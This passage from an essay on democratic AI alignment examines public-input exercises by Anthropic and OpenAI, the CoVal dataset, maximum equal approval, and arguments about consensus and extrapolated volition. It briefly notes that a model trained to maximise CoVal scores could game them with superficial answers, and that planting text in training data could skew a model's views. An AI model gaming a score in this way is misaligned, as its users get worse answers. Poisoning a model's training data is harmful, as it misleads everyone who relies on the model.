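- They wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They doubt that these mattered much, because participants soon supplied many more.
- They debated using All Our Ideas, another voting website, until just before the launch.
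- They used the same set of prompts to train both models. They now consider this a probable mistake, because some public principles may have had no bearing on those prompts.
- They reduced the weight of the harmlessness data after early models became annoying. One answered "hey" by apologising for its previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses.

The choice of prompts may have made the two models more alike than their constitutions were. The last adjustment changed the models' behaviour but not the text of either constitution. Huang and colleagues also doubt that they could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method, so a government or citizens' group repeating the exercise would probably need a developer's cooperation.

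### Comparing people's choices with OpenAI's rules

In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, roughly 1,000 participants each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. Showing participants specific responses avoids one weakness of Anthropic's exercise, in which people voted on abstract rules without seeing how a model might apply them.

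To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

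The 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If OpenAI compared the responses two at a time, as its later work does, random rankings would match people's choices half the time. People also disagree with one another, so no single ranking could match them all. And the ranker might have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec, because its earlier training included data on human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the ranker read the rules. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would better show how much of the agreement came from the rules.

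OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether that wording brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method had missed this.

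OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way, and adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. One adopted change clarified the rule on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the exercise. The rule already allowed general persuasive content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group. The new wording keeps that limit but makes clear that content for a broad audience can be about any subject, including a particular politician or party.

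OwnYourAI and the website LLMBase report that reviewers did not adopt two other proposals with considerable support. Many participants wanted models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI worried about individual targeting on a large scale. Many also wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI deferred that change, saying it needed more research and product work.

There is a good argument against simply following the rankings. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a tailored political message that seems harmless by itself could be dangerous if someone sends a different version to each of ten million voters. OpenAI also points out that people judged erotica without considering children's safety. But both problems partly result from how the company designed the exercise, and a longer process could have told participants about these risks and asked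 them to judge again.

OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted what they meant. A final vote, like the one on Konya and colleagues' policies, would have been especially useful because OpenAI inferred general rules from reactions to particular responses.

Two passages in the October 2025 Model Spec cover subjects that came up in the exercise. Under one, models should respond supportively to a credible risk of suicide even if the user has not stated an intention. The other is an example in which a model criticises conversion therapy as unscientific. OpenAI could have added either passage for other reasons, so the match is only weak evidence of the public's influence.

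The public is also likely to have the least influence over the strictest rules. The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Root rules have the highest level, and neither developers nor users can override them. Guidelines have the lowest, and a model can set them aside because of the context. For example, a model should avoid swearing unless a user wants it to talk like a realistic pirate. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a change from public input if the rule has a higher level of authority.

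### Recording people's reasons in CoVal

A ranking shows which response someone preferred but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released a dataset of the reasons participants in OpenAI's exercise gave. For each prompt, they rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

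The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to stick to the economic advantages and another is to assess the effects on gender equality. A shorter version, CoVal-core, has up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For this question, it includes the gender equality criterion but not the one about sticking to economics. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

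The full version also gives a response a score. Each criterion that the response meets contributes:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The total is then divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives only a little more weight to criteria that many people rated. A criterion that 16 people rated 8 on average contributes 8 × 2 = 16. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10, and that nobody else has seen, contributes 10 × 1 = 10, which is more than half as much.

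To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh responses to 140 prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the averaged order for about three quarters of the pairs. The criteria therefore capture something about the group's preferences but poorly predict what any particular person wants.

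The main advantage of CoVal is that people can see and dispute the criteria behind a score. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of its four core criteria was that the response should affirm same-sex relationships as morally and socially equal to heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would object if a model followed this criterion, and other people would object if it didn't. A single approval figure would hide that dispute, but with CoVal a critic can remove the criterion and check whether one model still scores higher than another.

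Hitzig and colleagues intend CoVal mainly for research and diagnosis. They warn that training a model to maximise the score could produce long responses that address each criterion superficially. A high score is also not necessarily desirable, because the criteria include the participants' biases.

### Who has the final say

Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public constitution. When the company published the results in October 2023, its commercial model, Claude, still used a constitution put together by its employees, so the participants' votes did not set the rules for the product people were using.

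OpenAI has changed some of the rules in its Model Spec in response to the public. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) says that early findings from pilot studies with around 1,000 people directly informed some modifications. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes since the first version have come from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. It also says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

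According to the same account, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. The public can comment but has no vote or veto. OpenAI says its contributors can often reach real consensus when they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Participants in the 2025 exercise had no similar chance to negotiate trade-offs with one another.

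Outsiders often cannot tell what the public contributed. For example, OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. The changes included clearer principles on how models should relate to teenagers, guidance on questions with false premises, and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The announcement in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not attribute any of these changes to public input, though feedback could have contributed to them.

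Outsiders can more easily check whether models follow the published rules. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's requirements as possible. The company reports that compliance has improved over successive models, but that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Huang and colleagues could not measure obedience to the public constitution. Tests like OpenAI's address that gap, and would be just as useful for checking rules that the public had written.

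OpenAI's Model Spec includes a commitment that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped. OpenAI could make public input more binding without giving up its power to reject dangerous proposals. For example, it could promise to adopt any proposal above a fixed level of support or publish its reasons for rejecting it. Its account of how it updates the Spec includes no such promise, so the public's role remains advisory.

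## Whether political consensus is a sound target for AI alignment

Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises assume that AI models should follow rules with broad public support. Some philosophers and AI researchers dispute this, but they are often arguing about different things, because people use "consensus" for at least three targets.

### Three targets

Suppose users often ask a model whether abortion should be legal. The developer could train it:

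- to give the answer that most people give
- to handle the question in a way that both sides accept, for example by setting out each side's case
- to follow whatever rule comes out of a fair procedure, such as a vote after a public debate.

A model can meet one of these targets and miss the others. For example, the minority may reject the majority's answer. Both sides may be happy with a rule that a company's staff wrote without consulting anyone, and a fair vote may adopt a rule that the losing side dislikes.

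Some criticism of "democratic AI" applies only to giving the majority's answer. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley points out that more Americans have a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, who led the slaveholding Confederacy in the Civil War. Masley adds that a model with the median American's views would be unsure about evolution. These examples are a good reason not to train models on majority opinion, but they are not much of an argument against rules for handling disputed questions.

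Developers mostly work on such rules. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic trains its Claude chatbot for "political even-handedness", which means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Konya and colleagues' vaccine policy was also such a rule. But Anthropic chose its rule itself, so even if both sides like it, whether the procedure was fair is still an open question.

### The case for consensus

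The philosopher John Rawls observed that reasonable people hold different religious and moral beliefs and will continue to. They can still share principles for living together if each person supports those principles for their own reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. For example, one person may support human rights because life is sacred, another because states owe them to citizens, and a third because they make people better off.

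Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in 2020. He argued that even if a developer discovered the true moral theory, evidence and argument would not persuade everyone else to accept it. Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel concluded that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can all regard as fair.

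In an overlapping consensus, people must support a principle for reasons of their own and still support it once they have seen it in use. A single vote, like the one behind the 72% figure, cannot show whether support would last, however high the percentage.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case against leaving the choice of rules to developers or other experts. Showing that a set of rules was correct would justify imposing it, but nobody can do so, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether moral questions have correct answers. Letting everyone affected have a say is meant to provide a political justification in place of the missing theoretical one.

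Some supporters of political consensus as an alignment target cite Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that a large group is likely to choose well. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of picking the better of two rules, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter's chance is 45%, the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. The theorem assumes that votes are independent, but real voters influence one another. It also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is one of the things people were unsure about. A panel of experts could use the same theorem to defend its own votes.

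Steingrüber and Baum think a better argument is that an expert-written rule may coerce users illegitimately. This argument requires that a model's rules can coerce people, which is less plausible for someone who can easily switch to a competing assistant than for someone whose employer, school and government all use the same one. They suggest safeguards against an AI monopoly and a combination of expert judgement and public input. For instance, the public could identify the considerations that matter and experts could add any that people had missed.

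Two other philosophers, Schuster and Kilov, argue that existing methods cannot justify a model's answers to morally controversial questions. According to MINT's summary, *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, these methods include crowdsourced judgements, training on human feedback and constitutional AI. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting rules into a model, and that any of them can work with rules from experts or from the public. Collective Constitutional AI supports this reply because it used the same training method for Anthropic's constitution and the public's. But the reply shows only that these techniques are compatible with a legitimate choice of rules, which somebody still has to make.

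### Maximum equal approval

The US government has made the question more pressing by requiring agencies to buy AI models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, there is no standard way to judge whether a model meets these requirements.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a measurable standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, a model should answer a controversial question in the way that gets the highest approval rate that is equal on every side. Approving an answer means agreeing that it fairly includes one's own view, among others. Stray based the idea on Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes so that the main participants agree their views are presented accurately.

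Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* on 20 US issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts and collected eight responses to each. Five were ordinary responses from different AI models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced response gave a short paragraph of arguments from each side and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 participants each stated their positions on four issues and rated one response per issue.

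The ratings run from 0 (strongly disagree with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages over all 20 issues.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
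| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| GPT, written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Finding the response with maximum equal approval takes two steps:

1. Discard every response that another one beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The remaining responses form the Pareto frontier. Here the balanced response eliminates Gemini's and Grok's, and Claude's eliminates Llama's.
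2. From the rest, choose the response with the smallest gap between the sides.

The rule selects the balanced response. Approval of Grok's response is just as even between the two sides, but the first step excludes it. Without that step, a response that both sides rated poorly could count as neutral. If a response on the frontier has exactly equal approval from both sides, it also has the highest approval from its less favourable side, so the rule gives the same result as choosing by lowest-group support.

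Stray and colleagues applied the rule to each issue separately, and the balanced response won on 12 of the 20. On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. People rated the balanced response only about 0.06 lower than a response written for their own side, so a balanced model might not drive many users away. The gap was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced response than for the one that took their side.

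A response would score 0.75 if everybody merely chose "agree", so a score of 0.68 does not mean 68% approval. Each type of response received only about 186 ratings per issue, or 93 from each side if the sides were equal. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error for each side's average is about 0.06, so chance may have decided some of the 20 winners. The participants came from Prolific, and Prolific users in Konya and colleagues' samples were unusually enthusiastic about AI.

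Participants rated the balanced response and the one written for their own side almost equally fair, with a difference of at most two points on average. Many people apparently do not notice or do not mind one-sidedness in their own favour. Neither side's sense of fairness is therefore enough to produce balance, which has to come from comparing the two sides' ratings.

### Who counts as a side

To apply this rule, someone first has to define the sides. Stray's original example was the question "Is the current war in Gaza a genocide?" A small language model produced one answer leaning towards no, another leaning towards yes, and a third with arguments for both. Stray had not surveyed anyone but expected the third to do best, though even the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side. The winner could depend on whether the survey compared Israelis with Palestinians, American Democrats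 with Republicans, or people who say yes with people who say no.

Dividing an issue differently can reverse the result even when nobody changes their mind. In the 2026 study, everyone who thought abortion should be illegal in all or most cases was on one side. Suppose a quarter of that side wants a total ban, and participants judge two responses as follows:

| | Legal in all or most cases | Illegal in most cases | Illegal in all cases | The two "illegal" groups together |
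|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 70% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Response B | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

With two sides, each response gets the same approval from both sides, so response A wins because its approval is higher. With three sides, response B wins because A's approval ranges from 40% to 80% across the sides.

Stray and colleagues suggest letting the distribution of opinion determine the sides, using a form of the justified representation that Halpern and colleagues applied to Polis comments. If a method is set to find five sides, any group with at least a fifth of the population and sufficiently similar views is guaranteed representation. This is better than having a developer pick the sides by hand, but the developer would still have to choose the number of sides and the population. The choice of population matters because a view held by a quarter of Americans may be rare worldwide.

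Fringe views are a further difficulty. Stray would not want a model to argue for a flat earth whenever someone asks about the planet's shape, but would want it to include the arguments if the user believed them or if an important policy depended on the issue. This is sensible in individual cases, though it leaves a lot to the model's judgment. Someone could also try to make a fringe view look common by planting text in the model's training data.

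### When the public is wrong

Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim voting on whether the Muslims may build a mosque. A majority vote would probably stop them. Requiring every group's approval helps the Muslims only if the rule applies to banning the mosque. If it applies to building the mosque, the Catholics can block it. The result depends on what happens when the groups disagree, and somebody has to decide that beforehand. Liberal democracies often do so with rights, such as freedom of worship, that an ordinary vote cannot remove.

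Even a view that every group shares can be wrong. Past societies accepted serious injustices, so Gabriel warned in 2020 against tying AI too closely to current moral views. Surveys also leave out some of those affected, including future generations and animals. But a company's employees may make the same mistakes if they set the rules instead, since they belong to the same society. The best protection against shared errors is probably to keep the rules open to revision. Konya and colleagues' policies included a promise of regular updates, which was popular.

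Approval does not make a factual claim true, which is why Stray and colleagues chose questions of value. They also predict that people will object to misleading arguments, which would push a model optimised for equal approval towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. Community Notes suggests that this pressure towards accuracy can fail, since disagreement between raters kept every correction of the Los Angeles vote-count rumour hidden.

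It therefore seems safer to settle factual disputes, such as one over a vote count, with evidence and to seek equal approval only in disputes about values. Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends on how many jobs would disappear and how much inequality someone will tolerate, and people's values affect which economists they trust.

### Power and conflict

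Giving both sides equal weight can favour whoever benefits from existing arrangements. If one group oppresses the other, an answer halfway between them is hardly neutral. Stray and colleagues take this objection seriously and make three replies. Less powerful groups are often smaller, so equal weight gives each of their members more influence. Openly favouring one side could drive the other to a different source of information. And people often disagree about which side has the power.

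The reply about group size works for many religious and ethnic minorities, but not for large groups with little power, such as women, who were at least half the population when they could not vote. The concern about driving people away is more persuasive for a general-purpose assistant than for a chatbot that advises tenants about their rights. Stray and colleagues accept this kind of difference, since they want some widely trusted neutral models but also see a place for AI that takes sides.

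Requiring consensus favours the status quo less when it applies to an AI's answers than when it applies to policies. A rule that no policy may change without support from both parties would keep the current police budget in place, but a balanced answer about police funding leaves the reader free to support a cut.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe's "agonistic" theory of democracy raises a deeper problem for the search for consensus. As Stray describes it, the theory assumes that factions have incompatible values and goals. Democracy needs them to treat one another as adversaries to compete against rather than enemies to destroy, but it does not need them to agree. On this view, a text that everyone can sign may do harm if it hides a conflict that people ought to fight out openly.

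Stray uses Mouffe's theory to support maximum equal approval. If opponents will not go away, excluding them from politics risks a struggle decided only by force, so a model should represent them fairly. This is a good defence of a response that presents each side's case side by side, because the conflict remains visible. It is a weaker defence of a single merged text, such as a group statement from the Habermas Machine, or of Anthropic's public constitution, which left out the dispute over whether liberty or the common good should come first.

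Some people do not want to see the other side's case. One participant objected to the idea that school vouchers were a two-sided issue, writing that there was "no place for school vouchers, period". Such reactions were uncommon. Only 4% of ratings of balanced responses were very low, compared with 14% for one-sided responses. Mouffe's objection applies even to a response that pleases nearly everyone, because it could still make politics seem more like a choice between reasonable perspectives than a contest that some people will lose.

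### Where agreement runs out

People can agree on a principle and still disagree about every hard case. In 2019, Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they were converging on five principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) but differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Similarly, human rights against violence have wide support but leave many of a developer's decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support.

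In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that this problem is inherent in alignment by principles. General principles rarely settle how they should be applied, and in a substantial share of the comparisons developers use for training, the principles either conflict or give no reason to prefer one response. The model then has to interpret them, and its interpretation may show only in its responses to users. Clearer wording would not solve this, because two clear principles can still conflict.

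The study of balanced responses offers a partial answer. People who will never agree on whether abortion should be legal can come much closer to agreeing on how a chatbot should discuss it. But this works because a chatbot can present both views. A model that moderates a website may be able to explain both sides of the argument about hate speech, but it must either remove a post or leave it up. As AI systems do more work on people's behalf, they will face more choices like this, and even if both sides approve equally of how a system explains an issue, that will not settle what it should do.

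### Groups that hold out

Maximum equal approval gives a small group as much influence as a large one, which can have strange results. Suppose 90% of a large group and 19% of a small group approve of one answer, while 20% of each approve of another. Unless some other answer has more than 20% approval in both groups, the rule selects the second, even though its approval is 70 points lower in the large group and only one point higher in the small one.

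A side can also gain by being hard to please. Suppose the possible answers range from one that fully favours side A to one that fully favours side B. A's approval falls steadily from 80% to 40% across this range, while B's rises from 40% to 80%. The rule picks the middle answer, which 60% of each side approves. If half of the people on side B who approve of any given answer withhold their approval, B's approval rises only from 20% to 40%. The two sides' approval is then equal only at the answer that fully favours B, where both are at 40%.

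The averages in the 2026 study showed nothing this extreme, and participants did not know how the researchers had produced each response. A company that used such ratings to train a popular model would attract more organised efforts to influence the ratings.

Both problems have possible remedies. Stray and colleagues mention making each side's approval proportional to its size, and the proportional veto core gives a group blocking power in proportion to its size. To discourage holding out, an organiser could divide each side's approval by the highest level that side gives to any answer. In the example, the middle answer would then get 75% of each side's maximum and win again. But this would also discount the low ratings of a group that had good reasons to distrust all the answers.

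### Alternatives to a shared answer

People who can't agree on the rules may still be able to agree on how to choose them. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk based on work with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argues that AI should be aligned with whatever principles come out of fair processes. Developers often say that AI should follow human intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless, but Gabriel objects that these standards give too little guidance when an AI system affects several people, and that they don't address the need to justify the system to those people.

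A fair process can reach a decision without consensus. People who lose a vote often accept the result because they had a hearing and can try again. But people may disagree about what makes a process fair, including who may vote and whether a majority is enough, and a vote on the voting rules would raise the same questions. Courts and legislatures have this problem too and still function, but they have had a long time to earn acceptance, and no comparable institution yet sets the rules for AI models.

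A more radical proposal is to stop looking for a single set of norms. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo et al., 2025) compares society to a patchwork of communities that live by different norms, and argues that AI systems should fit the norms of the community they are in. Under this proposal, communities still need shared ways of learning, adapting and resolving conflicts before they escalate.

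The patchwork proposal suits questions of manners, humour or religious practice, where one community's choice has little effect on others, but is less suitable when the effects spread. If one community lets its AI systems help design biological weapons, its neighbours cannot protect themselves by having stricter norms. Critics who worry about very capable AI think the hard problem is getting such a system to respect any norms at all, even one that practically everyone shares, such as not killing people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for many years, has said that moral dilemmas on which sensible people disagree are not the difficulty. If these critics are right, neither the search for consensus nor the patchwork proposal addresses the main danger.

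Developers could also offer several defaults or let users adjust a model's political outlook within limits. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that true neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) describes eight ways to do so, which apply variously to single outputs, whole systems, or the range of systems available. It says researchers still need to find out which ones are feasible and which ones users value.

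A liberal model and a conservative model would fit many people badly. In the 2026 study, views on labour unions and the death penalty had little connection with the main liberal–conservative divide, and participants often mixed liberal and conservative answers. Stray also objects that partisan models would put people in comfortable filter bubbles, and that no designer can foresee every dispute. For example, some language models have given different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Personalisation seems most defensible when it changes tone, emphasis and the order of arguments but gives everyone the same facts. Developers would still have to choose a default, since many users never change their settings.

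### Acting on what humanity wants

So far, a bad rule has at worst produced a biased answer or a wrong decision that people can reverse. It could do much more harm in an AI system that is powerful enough to reshape the world and acts on what it takes humanity to want. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for such a system. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were the kind of people they hope to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

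The proposal tries to answer two of the objections to ordinary consensus. It does not lock in today's moral errors, because better-informed people might reject them, and it gives no special weight to the values of whoever builds the AI. In a sense, it replaces actual deliberation with a prediction of how an ideal deliberation would end.

That prediction would be extremely hard to check. People can vote on a statement from the Habermas Machine, but nobody can ask their wiser self whether an AI has guessed correctly. The language models that Wali and Tayyab tested could not reliably predict how one weekend of discussion would change Americans' feelings about the other party. A far more capable system might do better, but its users would largely have to trust its result. Extrapolation also involves moral choices, such as which of a person's wishes count as mistakes.

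A more basic objection applies to any AI that pursues a group's will, however accurately it measures that will. People have wishes about how others should live, and some want others to suffer. Suppose 950 members of a group of 1,000 want the other 50 to give up their religion. Even if the AI treats each minority member's wish to keep it as 15 times as strong, the majority's total is larger, 950 to 750, so the AI forces the 50 to give it up. Being better informed might not change the majority's wishes, since a well-informed person can still be cruel.

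Requiring unanimity would protect a minority only if its members were safe when no agreement was reached. If failing to agree gave each faction a share of the AI's power to use as it liked, the majority could threaten to use its share against the minority, who might then consent to something terrible to avoid something worse. In ordinary politics, people in this position can sometimes emigrate, go to court, resist or wait for the next election. A sufficiently powerful AI could close off all of these options.

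The natural reply is to protect individuals before combining anyone's wishes, for instance by giving each person a veto over how the AI treats them. This would stop the forced conversion, but it would require deciding which matters concern one person and which concern everyone, and the Catholics and Muslims in Masley's town disagree about that. The protection would also be useless to the people who need it most if the group could vote it away, so its justification cannot rest on the group's will alone.
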